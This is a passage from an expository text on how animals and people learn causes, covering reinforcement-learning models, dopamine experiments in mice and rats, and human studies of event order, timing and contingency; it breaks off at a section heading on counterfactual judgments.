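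With this rule, a learner that senses air pressure can avoid treating a barometer's falling needle as a cause of storms. Low pressure raises the chance of a storm from 10% to 80%, so it ends up with a strength of 0.7. The background ends up with 0.1, and the needle with zero because it adds nothing to the prediction. A learner that can't sense pressure gives the needle a strength of 0.57.

### The temporal-difference rule

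Rescorla and Wagner's rule works on whole trials, which experimenters can mark off but animals can't. It also takes no account of delay. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version that updates from moment to moment. The learner is always in some state s, such as "one second after the tone", and each state has a value V(s), the total future reward it leads the learner to expect, with later rewards counting for less. The error at time t is

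δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the learner then adds αδₜ to V(sₜ). Here rₜ is the reward at that moment, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number just below 1 that shrinks delayed rewards.

Suppose a tone is followed by a pause and then by food worth 1, with α at 0.5 and γ at 1. On the first trial, the unexpected food raises the value of the pause to 0.5. The tone gains nothing, because the pause still had no value when it followed the tone. On the second trial, the pause is worth 0.5 when it follows the tone, so the tone's value rises to 0.25. On the third, it reaches 0.5. Value passes back from the food one step at a time. Garcia's rats are a problem for this account, because a chain from a drink to an illness hours later would need very many steps.

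When a cue arrives without food, the error is γV(cue) − V(before the cue), so the cue gets credit only to the extent that it predicts more than the animal already expected. The last term makes the error depend on contingency, because if food often comes without the cue, the moments before the cue gain value and the error shrinks.

The rule became central to neuroscience in the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons' firing changed as δ does. They fired when the monkey received unexpected juice. Once a light had come to predict the juice, they fired at the light instead, and they fell quiet if the juice didn't come.

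### Information and rate

Harris and Gallistel prefer to describe learning in terms of rates. C is the average time between outcomes, and T is the average time from the start of the cue to the outcome. If food comes only after the cue, C/T is how many times sooner the animal can expect food once the cue appears. The logarithm of that ratio is the information that the cue gives about when food will come. If the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the cue gives no information, as with Rescorla's tone when shocks came equally often without it.

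Researchers trained 14 groups of rats with a small light inside the feeder, followed by food. The groups differed in the ratio C/T, where C is the average time between food deliveries and T is the average time from the light to the food. In one group C was 63 seconds and T was 42 seconds, a ratio of 1.5. In another C was 4,200 seconds and T was 14 seconds, a ratio of 300. Rats with higher ratios needed fewer trials before they searched the feeder more when the light was on. In pigeons, doubling the ratio roughly halves the number of trials needed. The effect was somewhat smaller in the rats, where doubling C/T − 1 cut the number of trials by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, and individual rats varied widely.

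After long training, how often the rats poked into the feeder during the light depended on the rate 1/T, and how often they did so between lights depended on the rate 1/C. A single strength for the light, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, wouldn't preserve both 1/T and 1/C.

This approach makes Garcia's delays less surprising. If a rat falls ill once every two months and had a drink three hours before the illness, the ratio of the time between illnesses to the delay is 480, higher than any ratio Harris and Gallistel tested. The approach doesn't explain why the rat blames the drink and ignores a click heard at the same time as the drink.

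A cue can also be informative because it signals that no reward will come. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) describes mice that could earn food except during an 80-second tone. Dopamine in the mice's brains changed sharply when the tone began and when it ended, although no food arrived at either moment.

### Looking back from the reward

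In all these accounts, the animal predicts what will follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to what came before it. Cues are much more common than rewards, so searching memory when something important happens takes less work than making predictions from every sight and sound. Jeong and colleagues call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

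Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, write out its first steps. Each time a cue occurs it leaves a memory trace that fades at a rate set by τ:

E(t) = Σ e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

where the tᵢ are the past times of the cue. The animal keeps two running averages of this trace. It updates one only when a reward comes, and the other all the time:

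- at rewards: M(cue, reward) ← M(cue, reward) + α[E − M(cue, reward)]
- continually: M(cue) ← M(cue) + α₀[E − M(cue)]

The retrospective contingency is M(cue, reward) − M(cue). It is positive if the cue is fresher in memory at rewards than at other times. Suppose the cue's memory trace averages 0.8 at rewards and 0.1 overall, so the contingency is 0.7. If the experimenter doubles the number of rewards by adding new ones at random moments, the average at rewards drops to 0.45 and the contingency to 0.35.

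To decide what to do when a cue appears, the animal needs the forward probability, which it gets by Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

In the barometer example, the needle had fallen before 65% of storms. Storms came on 24% of days and the needle fell on 23%, so the chance of a storm after a fall is 0.65 × 0.24/0.23, or 0.68. Counting how often storms followed falls gives the same figure. The model then takes a weighted average of the forward and backward contingencies, called the "net contingency", and adjusts it for what other cues already explain. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine signals this adjusted value.

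Their term "causal learning" overstates the result, because a retrospective test is no better than a prospective one at ruling out a common cause. A barometer's falling needle would easily pass the retrospective test as a cause of storms, even though both result from falling air pressure.

The two directions differ when rewards stop. If the cue keeps coming without food, p(reward) and the prediction both fall to zero. But p(cue | reward) doesn't change, because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. That would explain why animals relearn an extinguished habit so fast.

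Jeong and colleagues compared ANCCR with temporal-difference learning in eleven tests on mice. In one, eight mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. Under temporal-difference learning, prediction errors should shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The dopamine response grew instead, as ANCCR predicts. In another test, reward still reliably followed a cue, but the mice also received extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the cue faded faster than when the experimenters stopped giving rewards altogether.

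### The dispute over dopamine

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with a control experiment. They taught 30 mice that odour A brought water 75% of the time and odour B never did. Another 40% of trials had no odour and no water. They then split the mice into three groups. The first continued as before. The second also got water without warning on 75% of the formerly empty trials. The third got the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

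The contingency of odour A, by the usual formula, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups given extra water, and half of all their rewards now came without odour A before them. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell much further than the third group's. Neither ΔP nor ANCCR distinguishes the two groups, and Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 settings of ANCCR's parameters without reproducing the result.

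Temporal-difference learning can explain it if mice also attach a value to the time between trials. For a rough calculation, we can count only the next event and assume that waiting for it halves its value, and that waiting from an odour to its water halves it again. Odour A is then worth 0.375 in every group.

| Extra water | Value just before odour A | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.30 |
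| Without warning | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| After odour C | 0.15 | 0.225 |

When water can come at any moment, the mouse already has a fairly high expectation of water before odour A, so the odour raises it less. If odour C always comes before the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing knows it still has to wait. Qian and colleagues' model is a more detailed version of this explanation, and it implies that odour A should raise the expectation less if water followed odour C sooner.

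The value of odour A is the same in all three rows, because water still follows it 75% of the time, yet the mice licked less. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) finds that licking in such experiments follows the dopamine response and not the value. On that view, the mice licked less because odour A made less difference to whether water came, not because they had come to think water less likely after it.

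Dopamine's role in learning may not involve value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Melissa Sharpe and colleagues switched on dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats learned what followed the cues, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves, as they should have under the simplest temporal-difference account.

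Supporters of ANCCR have since produced a result that is hard for their opponents to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water. Mice with a minute between trials took 94 trials to learn, while those with ten minutes between trials took 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so giving the mice about a tenth as many trials did not slow learning. This pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to 10 minutes but not for gaps of an hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

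Burke and colleagues tested whether the speed of learning depends on the time between tones or the time between rewards. They kept the tones a minute apart and gave mice sugar water after only half of them. The mice should have needed about 91 rewards to learn if the spacing of tones mattered, and about 44 if the spacing of rewards did. They needed 45. This result is also hard to explain with the C/T theory, since skipping half of the rewards doubles both C and T and leaves their ratio unchanged.

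ANCCR predicts the scaling from Bayes' rule. The animal updates p(cue | reward) only at rewards but updates p(reward)/p(cue) continuously. Both must cover the same stretch of the past, or the calculation mixes old information with new. So if rewards are ten times rarer, each must count about ten times as much. The temporal-difference rule gives no reason for this scaling, but it can be added. When Burke and colleagues added it, the temporal-difference model fit much better, though still worse than ANCCR.

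Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, respond to the question of odour C by arguing that the mice treated it as partly the same as odour A. If so, a cue of that general kind still came before every reward, which would protect odour A's association with reward. They point out that Qian and colleagues' mice learned about odour C unusually fast, as expected if the mice were generalising from odour A.

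This explanation is plausible, but it makes the model fit the result by adding a process that the model didn't contain. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues complained that temporal-difference theorists can fit almost anything by choosing suitable states, and generalisation between cues gives ANCCR theorists some of the same freedom. Replacing odour C with something quite unlike odour A, such as a flash of light, would test the explanation. If generalisation is responsible, odour A should lose its protection.

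The 2026 paper also reports new experiments that don't depend on this reply. Mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A alone, without sugar, until they stopped licking. These mice relearned tone A within a few trials once the rewards resumed. A second group heard the same unrewarded tone A trials mixed with rewarded trials of tone B. They relearned tone A as slowly as if they had never learned it, and 40% never did. In a third group, the rewarded B trials came on later days, after the mice had stopped responding to tone A, and relearning was slow again. Getting sugar without hearing tone A first seems to have erased the memory, as ANCCR predicts.

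ANCCR as first published can't explain the results from Qian and colleagues' control group, and temporal-difference learning with a fixed learning rate can't explain those from Burke and colleagues' mice. Proponents of both models agree that the animal compares the outcome with some baseline, but disagree about when it makes the comparison and whether it starts from the cue or the reward.

### A tone the rat made and a tone it heard

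In nearly all these experiments, the cue predicts the outcome but doesn't cause it. A computer releases odour A and then the water, so it is the common cause of both, and the water would still come if the mouse's nose were blocked. A mouse that licks at odour A has correctly predicted the water, but we can't tell from the licking whether it thinks the odour produces the water.

Actions are more revealing, because an animal that presses a lever now and then is running a crude experiment. In 1980 Lynn Hammond gave thirsty rats water for pressing a lever, then made water just as likely when they didn't press. The rats pressed much less, having compared what happened when they pressed with what happened when they didn't. Because they decided when to press, this comparison is close to one made by intervening.

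In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats could work out the result of an intervention they had never tried. The rats first learned that a light came before a tone, and separately that the same light came before sugar water. The light corresponded to air pressure, the tone to the barometer and the sugar water to the storm. The experimenters then put a new lever in the cage. For some rats, pressing it sounded the tone, while others heard the tone whether they pressed or not.

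Hearing the tone gives a rat reason to think that the light has been on and that sugar is due, unless the rat made the tone itself. Rats that only heard the tone searched for sugar more often than rats that had produced it. Producing a noise didn't reduce searching when the noise had come directly before sugar in training, and producing the tone didn't reduce it when the training order had been tone, light, sugar. One would expect this pattern from rats that knew which events caused which.

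Dominic Dwyer, John Starns and Robert Honey offered a simpler explanation in 2009. A rat at the lever can't search the feeder, so pressing would reduce searching even in a rat with no idea of causes. The noise was linked directly to sugar, so it could have drawn rats to the feeder strongly enough to overcome this, while the tone, linked to sugar only through the light, could not. The sequence of tone, light and sugar is harder to explain this way, because the tone's link was indirect there too. One also has to assume that this link was stronger because the tone came first.

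Blaisdell's experiment is weak evidence that rats reason causally, because Dwyer and colleagues' explanation requires only abilities that everyone agrees rats have. The original result also depends on a single measure, how much the rats searched the feeder, which pressing a lever inevitably disrupts. An experiment in which the action didn't take the rat away from the feeder would be a fairer test.

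### Short of counterfactuals

Suppose food comes 60% of the time after a tone and 40% of the time without one. A rat that has learned this perfectly gives the tone a strength of 0.2, the difference between the two rates. If the tone sounds today and food comes, the rat can't tell from that average whether the food would have come anyway, even with more training. In the same way, the drug trial couldn't show what caused Alice's recovery.

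Qian and colleagues describe the value before a cue as a counterfactual prediction because it is what the animal would have expected if the cue hadn't come. They add that the temporal-difference error matches the causal effect of an action only if the learner can observe everything relevant and nothing confounds the comparison. Even then, the error matches only the average effect across situations of that kind. For a mouse that can't see the computer, subtracting the earlier value shows how much the odour changed the mouse's forecast. To find out what would have happened without the odour, the mouse would have to remove only the odour and leave the computer's program unchanged.

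The best sign that rats consider alternatives on a single occasion comes from a 2014 experiment by Adam Steiner and David Redish. Rats ran between four feeding places, where a sound on arrival signaled how long they would have to wait. Sometimes a rat passed up a short wait and then met a long one. It often stopped and looked back, and cells in its brain became active in the pattern associated with the place it had left. The rat seems to have been thinking of the meal it had missed. But the sound had already signaled the wait for that meal, so the rat could remember the alternative without working out what would have happened.

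## Human experiments on the order and timing of events

Experimenters can ask people what causes what, but must infer a rat's causal beliefs from its licking or lever pressing. They can also easily show people events whose order suggests one causal structure while their covariation (which events occur together, and how often) suggests another.

### A virus in a network

In 2006 the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman ran an experiment with an imaginary computer virus, described in *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time* (Gong, Pacer and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched 100 clips of the virus appearing on four computers, A, B, C and D, and then judged which computers were connected to which. They knew that a connection passed the virus on 80% of the time, and that a computer could catch it only from another computer. In the true network, A infected B, and B infected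 both C and D. Lagnado and Sloman also warned participants that a computer might show the virus some time after catching it, so the order in which infections appeared was a poor guide to the order in which they happened.

In one condition, half the clips showed the virus on A first, then D, then C and finally B. Participants tended to choose the chain A→D→C→B, which matches that order. But at the stated rates, B would have the virus in about 29 of the 100 clips while C, D or both did not, which could not happen if the virus reached B only through D and then C. C and D never had the virus without B, as one would expect if they caught it from B.

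Participants had some excuse. The order is visible in every clip, whereas covariation emerges only from comparing dozens of them, and outside the laboratory the computer that shows a virus first often did catch it first. But they had been warned about the delays, and other experimenters have found that people go on using timing even after instructions to ignore it. (The 2006 paper's table of judgments contains errors, and Gong and colleagues have posted a corrected one.)

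### Acting and watching for changes

Two years before the virus experiment, Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, asked whether people learn causal structure better by acting than by watching. Participants either observed a causal chain with unreliable links or set its events themselves, then chose the model most likely to have produced what they saw. Those who intervened chose correctly more often. Two further experiments ruled out the extra information that interventions provide as the reason for this advantage. A fourth supported a simpler explanation, that people take whatever changes after their own action to be its effect.

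So part of the advantage of intervening came from temporal succession. The rule these people followed has the same form as the post hoc fallacy, but it is much less likely to mislead someone who acts than someone who watches, because a freely chosen action seldom shares a cause with the change that follows it. People using the rule still can't tell direct effects from indirect ones, since pressing the first switch in a chain changes everything further along.

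Benjamin Rottman and Frank Keil found a similar reliance on change in 2012. Suppose an amoeba can produce two hormones and is now producing neither. You stimulate it to make the first, and the second appears too. You would probably conclude that the first hormone causes the second, but not if the second had been there all along. The two cases look the same in a contingency table, because both hormones are present in each. In seven experiments, people compared each state with the one just before it, much as Holland's person with the light switch does, and inferred that the variable they had changed caused whatever else had changed. They did so even when the story said that each measurement came from a new amoeba, so that comparing it with the previous one should have revealed little.

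### The order model

*Time in Causal Structure Learning* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) works out how much the order of events ought to count as evidence about causal structure. For example, a device might have three lights, A, B and E, which each come on once. The links between them always work but take varying amounts of time. The "order model" rules out any structure in which an effect would come before its cause or at the same time. For each remaining structure, it treats all the orders the structure allows as equally likely.

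A chain A→B→E allows only one order. A fork, in which A causes B and E separately, allows three: A, B, E; A, E, B; and A followed by B and E together. The order A, B, E therefore has probability 1 under the chain and 1/3 under the fork. Seeing it once favours the chain by 3 to 1, and seeing it twice by 9 to 1. Bramley and colleagues gave participants seven structures to choose from. If all seven are equally likely at the start, the results are:

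| Structure | Orders allowed | After A, B, E once | After A, B, E twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A→B→E | 1 | 48% | 77% |
| Fork from A | 3 | 16% | 8.5% |
| E needs both A and B | 3 | 16% | 8.5% |
| A→E, with B unconnected | 5 | 10% | 3% |
| B→E, with A unconnected | 5 | 10% | 3% |
| Chain B→A→E | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fork from B | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The chain gains more support because it allows fewer orders of events. A single clip in the order A, E, B would rule it out, however many earlier clips had shown A, B, E.

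The 3 to 1 odds depend on treating the three orders of the fork as equally likely. If delays vary freely, two lights almost never come on at exactly the same moment, which leaves two orders and odds of 2 to 1. If A always lights B faster than it lights E, the fork also produces A, B, E every time, and the order no longer favours either structure. People don't treat the three orders as equally likely. When Bramley and colleagues asked 40 participants how often a fork would produce each order, the participants gave the most weight to B and E coming on together.

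Even so, the order model describes people's judgments well when they have seen little evidence. In one experiment, 31 people replayed a single clip of each of nine devices and then divided 100 points among the seven structures. Their average judgments correlated at 0.90 with the order model and at 0.80 with a model that also expects the links in a device to take similar times. In the main clips, A came on first and E a second later. Moving B from just after A to just before E shifted some points from one structure to another, but the chain stayed the most popular answer.

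People change their minds more slowly than they would if they followed the model. Bramley, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014), in *The order of things*, showed 86 people three clips of a device, asked for a judgment, and then showed a fourth clip. For one device, the first three clips suggested that E needed both A and B, and participants gave that structure 53 points on average. In the fourth clip, E came on before B, which rules out that structure and leaves only A→E. Participants raised A→E from 7 points to 37, where the model gives it 100, and still gave 20 to the excluded structure. Some may have forgotten that E needed both lights, since people in the later experiments also tended to assume that either cause alone was enough.

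The same experiment tested whether people allow a cause and its effect to be simultaneous. A version of the model that forbids this matched the most popular first judgment for 81% of devices, and a version that allows it matched it for 63%. Most people seem to assume that in an unfamiliar device a cause must come before its effect, as Hume held and Kant disputed with his example of a ball on a cushion.

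### Telling a chain from a fork by the delays

When events always come in the same order, only their timing can help people tell one causal structure from another. Bramley and colleagues gave 104 students a device with a starting component, S, and two others, A and B. The students clicked on S and watched A and then B light up. They had to decide whether S lit A and A lit B (a chain) or S lit both separately (a fork). A came on about a second after S, often several tenths of a second earlier or later. B followed A by almost exactly one second in the clearest chain, and followed S by almost exactly two seconds in the clearest fork.

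| A lights after | B lights after, in the chain | B lights after, in the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 1.0 second | 2.0 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

Delaying A also delays B in a chain, where A causes B, but not in a fork, where a common cause produces both. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and brings a storm, so a sticky needle that falls an hour late doesn't delay the storm.

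After testing a device six times, students gave the chain about 10 more points out of 100 when it was the true structure than when the fork was. The difference was 22 points after 12 tests, and 34 after they saw a chart of all 12 timelines. People can therefore tell the two structures apart by timing alone, though not very well without a chart. An ideal learner would be nearly certain about the clearest fork after a few tests, but the students did no better than chance on it until they saw the chart. Order was still a stronger cue than timing. When B came before A in one of the 12 clips, students gave the chain about 20 fewer points than they did for forks with no such reversal.

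The students' judgments followed the variability of the gap between A and B more closely than they followed the ideal learner's answers. Bramley and colleagues suggest that many students began by assuming a chain and rejected it only if that gap varied too much. This would explain why the students had trouble with the clearest fork, since noticing that B always comes two seconds after S requires ignoring the light that comes on in between.

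A's delay has to vary, because if A always came on after exactly one second, only the middle row of the table would occur and the two structures would look the same. In a follow-up with 60 people, Bramley and colleagues made A's delay nearly constant, and participants mostly defaulted to the chain.

Timing provides a contrast here between occasions when A is early and occasions when it is late. The students started the device themselves, so something other than S must make B late when A is late. That could be A, but it could also be a hidden clock that sets off A at varying times and B a second later. The students didn't have to consider a hidden clock, since they had only two structures to choose from.

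### Sorting events into trials

A contrast can come from timing, and it also depends on timing. Calculating ΔP requires dividing the record into occasions with the candidate cause and occasions without it. Psychologists usually do this for their participants by presenting separate trials. Everyday events come in a continuous stream, and Gong and colleagues argue that there is no neutral way to divide it.

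Suppose a man takes a pill at 8 p.m. on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and has a stomach ache at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. Whether the pill seems to cause the aches or to prevent them depends on where each day begins:

| Each day runs from | Aches on days with a pill | Aches on days without one | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to midnight | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −1 |
| 6 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | +1 |

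If he counts in two-day blocks starting on Monday, every block contains a pill and an ache, so he has no block without a pill for comparison. To choose how to divide the days, he needs some idea of how long a pill takes to upset a stomach.

In a 2002 study by York Hagmayer and Michael Waldmann, people's beliefs about how long a cause takes to act determined which comparison they made. Participants judged whether a measure kept mosquitoes away. When the measure was an insecticide, they compared fields with and without it. When it was planting flowers, they looked at the mosquitoes a year later, presumably because flowers take longer to change an insect population.

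The bacteria experiments that Gong and colleagues describe illustrate the same point numerically. In 2007 James Greville and Marc Buehner showed people five days of records for 40 bacterial cultures treated with radiation and 40 untreated ones. In the untreated group, eight might die each day. In the treated group, the daily deaths might be 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, or the same numbers in reverse. Every culture is dead by the fifth day in each case, so ΔP for the whole period is zero. But people judged the radiation more harmful when the deaths came early and more beneficial when they came late. That seems right, because a single count at the end can't show that a culture that dies on day one instead of day three has lost two days of life.

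Tianwei Gong and Neil Bramley repeated the experiment in 2024 with cultures that mostly survived. In one example, the daily deaths were 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 with treatment and 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2 without it, so 10 cultures died in each group. People who believed the study was over judged rising deaths less harmful than falling ones, as before. People who believed it was still running judged rising deaths more harmful, apparently because they expected the worst to come later.

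The argument about trials is weaker for randomised experiments. An investigator who checks for a vaccine's effects too soon will miss them, but if the vaccine was assigned at random, any real difference between the groups at that time is still an effect of the vaccine. The wrong time scale can hide an effect in such a trial, while in an uncontrolled record like the pill-taker's it can also reverse the effect's apparent sign.

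### Causes as changes in rate

Gong and colleagues avoid trials by describing a cause as something that changes how often its effect happens for a while. They begin with two kinds of event that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose stomach aches come at random, at a rate λ of one every two days. The probability density for the time t until the next ache is

λe^(−λt)

with an average of 1/λ, or two days. The average is the same from whatever moment one starts counting, even if the last ache was a week ago. So if pills have no effect, the average wait from a pill to the next ache is also two days. If pills cause aches, the rate rises after each pill and then falls back:

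rate at time t = λ₀ + Σ f(t − tᵢ)

Here λ₀ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier pills, and f gives the aches per day that one pill adds after a given delay. f is a gamma curve, which can peak early or late and be narrow or broad. The learner then judges whether the recorded aches are more probable with the background alone or with the background and pills together, averaging over all the background rates and delays that seem possible.

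The learner is still comparing what happens after a cause with what happens otherwise. It doesn't need to know the delay in advance, because it can estimate the delay along with the causal link. This weakens the argument about trials somewhat, because a person who doesn't know how fast a pill works can consider many delays at once, though they will need more data to reach a conclusion.

Gong and colleagues also describe a version for causes that produce a single effect each time. The learner lists every way of attributing the aches to particular pills or to the background, and adds up their probabilities. With one possible cause and a background, k aches allow up to 2ᵏ attributions, or 1,024 for ten aches. The rate version doesn't need this list, so it works better for long records.

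### Why short, regular and expected delays count as evidence

People are more likely to infer that one event caused another when the delay between them is short. Gong and colleagues show that an ideal learner with a perfect memory would have the same preference, although it is usually explained by the strain that long delays put on memory. Suppose that on five occasions one effect comes 20 seconds after its candidate cause and another comes 100 seconds after its own. If a learner's uncertainty about a delay grows in proportion to its length, the predictions for the slow cause are spread over a range five times as wide, so each observed delay has a fifth of the probability density. Background causes explain both effects equally well, so they are a more plausible alternative to the slow cause than to the fast one.

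If the background events are also five times rarer, the background explanation loses the same factor of five, and the disadvantage of the slow cause disappears. John Gibbon and colleagues found this pattern in pigeons. In 2010, Lagnado and Maarten Speekenbrink found something similar in people, using a game about which of three kinds of seismic wave caused earthquakes. The true cause acted after either three or six seconds, and trials with longer delays also lasted longer. People's ratings were clearly affected by how often other waves came between the cause and the earthquake, but not by the length of the delay. Gong and colleagues caution that both delays varied by about a tenth of a second, so the six-second delay was relatively more regular, which could have made up for its length.

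Regular timing matters for much the same reason. Greville and Buehner give the example of flashing our headlamps at a red traffic light. If the light always changes about ten seconds later, we may begin to suspect a connection, but we'd be less inclined to if the delay varied widely. In their 2010 experiments, people gave higher causal ratings when delays ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds than when they ranged from 3 to 9, though both averaged 6. A hypothesis that allows for a wider range of delays assigns a lower probability to each one.

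A learner that simply discounts later outcomes should prefer the irregular delays. If an outcome loses half its value every three seconds, it is worth 0.25 after a regular delay of six seconds. Irregular delays of three and nine seconds give values of 0.5 and 0.125, which average 0.31. The preference for regular delays is therefore hard to explain by discounted reward alone.

Finally, people more readily infer that one event causes another when the delay between them matches what they know about how the cause works. In 1989 David Shanks and colleagues found that people who pressed a key to see whether it affected a display stopped noticing the connection when the delay was longer than about two seconds. Buehner and Jon May showed in 2002 and 2003 that delays weaken causal judgements less if people have reason to expect them, and in 2004 they eliminated the effect of delay by changing the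 instructions. The early experiments were also flawed because people pressed less often when delays were long, and so gathered less evidence. If they pressed again before an earlier press had taken effect, the new press could also seem to have failed.

A long delay can be better evidence of causation than a short one. In 2006 Buehner and Stuart McGregor had people watch a ball go into an apparatus and a light come on. Those who knew that the ball had to roll down to a switch judged more strongly that it had caused the light when the light came on after a few seconds than when it came on immediately. Closeness in time is therefore the natural guess for someone who doesn't know how the cause works, rather than a separate requirement for human causal learning, as Hume's first definition would make it.

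### How well the model fits

Gong and colleagues compared their model with seven sets of human judgments. Five come from the experiments on the virus, the two groups of bacteria, the earthquakes, and the chain and fork. In the sixth, people watched a device whose components could cause or prevent the activity of another component. In the seventh, people activated components themselves to find the links among three or four of them, and some of these links formed loops. The table gives the correlation between the model and people's judgments where Gong and colleagues calculated one.

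| Task | Version with single effects | Version with rates |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | not calculated | not calculated |
| Causing or preventing, regular background | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Causing or preventing, irregular background | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Finding links, no loops | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Finding links, with loops | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Bacteria, 2007 | not calculated | 0.94 |
| Bacteria, 2024 | not calculated | 0.76 |
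| Virus network | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Chain or fork | 0.68 | 0.81 |

For the earthquakes, both versions identified the true cause, as people did. These are good results for one framework across such different tasks, but neither version is best on every task. Each correlation also depends on one adjustable number that sets how sharply people choose between options. For the virus, the model reproduces people's mistake only because Gong and colleagues left the warning about delays out of the model. They assumed that people treated the order in which the virus appeared as the order in which it spread.

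A high correlation also doesn't show that people reason as the model does. When people set off components to look for links, they were less accurate than the model and did worse on devices with loops than on those without. The single-effect version of the model did better on devices with loops, because loops produce more events to learn from. Gong and colleagues present the model as an account of the problem people are solving, and expect people to solve it with shortcuts.

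All seven experiments included interventions, so hidden common causes were less of a problem than in ordinary observation. The model would wrongly infer that a falling barometer needle causes the storm if it were given only a record of barometer falls and storms. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved factor may make the structure that best fits the timing wrong, and that the way to make sure is to intervene.

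### The order in which people learn of events

People sometimes learn of an effect before its cause. For example, a doctor may see a rash before asking what the patient ate. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, tested whether this order matters. Participants saw 40 patients, one at a time, and then rated a medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In one session, they saw whether each patient had taken the medicine and then whether the patient had recovered. In the other, they saw this information in the reverse order.

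The order of the pictures made almost no difference to the ratings. In an experiment with 96 people, the average rating was 30 with the medicine first and 33 with the recovery first. In another, with 97 people, the averages were 41 and 39. These results are consistent with the virus experiment. People already know that patients take a medicine before it cures them, so the order of the pictures gave them no information about the order of events. People who watched the virus clips had no such knowledge to correct what they saw.

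The medicine in these experiments never worked, so the ratings show how much weight people give to succession when a comparison should override it. In the condition with frequent recoveries, 16 of 20 treated patients and 16 of 20 untreated patients recovered. ΔP was zero, yet people rated the medicine's effectiveness at about 44. When only 4 of 20 recovered in each group, they rated it at about 19. This bias toward higher ratings when recoveries were frequent was about the same size in both presentation orders, and the statistical evidence for that was fairly strong. The second experiment instead varied how many patients took the medicine. People also gave higher ratings when more patients were treated, but the evidence on whether presentation order changed this bias was inconclusive. The experiments did not test whether presentation order affects people's ability to detect a real cure.

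### Causal beliefs that change the reported order

People infer causes from the order of events, and *Time Reordered* (Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2016) found that the causes they perceive can also affect the order they report. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed people a single clip with three squares in a row. Square A moved up to B and stopped beside it. Then C, on the far side of B, moved away, and B moved about a third of a second later. Of the 29 people who saw this clip, 24 reported that B had moved before C, as it would in an ordinary collision. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado then removed square A, so that nothing seemed to push B, and showed the same movements of B and C to 30 other people. Of these, 25 reported the true order.

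People may have missed what B did and filled in the most likely story. A second experiment addressed this by asking people to pick out the clip they had seen from a pair, the other being a normal collision. Only 11 of 29 chose correctly, which is close enough to half that many of them may have been guessing. When B had stayed still throughout, 21 of 29 chose correctly, so people do notice whether B moves, but this doesn't show that they notice when it moves.

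People reported the wrong order with confidence, whether they saw it that way or reconstructed it a moment later. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado had found a similar result in an earlier study, using a causal rule that people had just learned from a computer game. Someone who already believes that B pushes C may therefore report an order that supports the belief, even if the events happened in a different order. The risk is greatest for events a fraction of a second apart, and a written or filmed record avoids it.

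### When children grasp that causes come first

Older studies conflicted on whether children understand temporal priority, the principle that causes precede their effects, at three or only at five. In 2013 Michelle Rankin and Teresa McCormack tested this with a jack-in-the-box. Children saw one ball roll down a runway, then the jack pop up, and then a second ball roll. Three- and four-year-olds chose the first ball as the cause more often than chance, and performance improved with age. Emma Tecwyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that even one- and two-year-olds grasp the principle.

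A child could choose the first ball without understanding the general principle that causes come before their effects. A learner that only links an event to what follows it, as the temporal-difference rule does, would also choose the first ball. A child who understood the principle should still reject the second ball when given another reason to suspect it, such as having seen it set off the jack before.

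Children also weigh timing against covariation. In 1976 Rosemary Mendelson and Thomas Shultz had four- to seven-year-olds choose between an event that reliably came some seconds before an effect and one that came immediately before it but less reliably. The children tended to choose the immediate event as the cause, unless the apparatus gave them a reason to expect a delay.

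## Human experiments on imagining what would have happened

People often want to know whether one event caused another on a particular occasion, not just what generally causes what. Under football's rules, a shot that a defender deflects into the net counts as an own goal only if it wasn't already on target. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues argue in *Eye-tracking causality* that people judge the causes of single events in much the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the candidate cause.

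### Running the scene again without the cause

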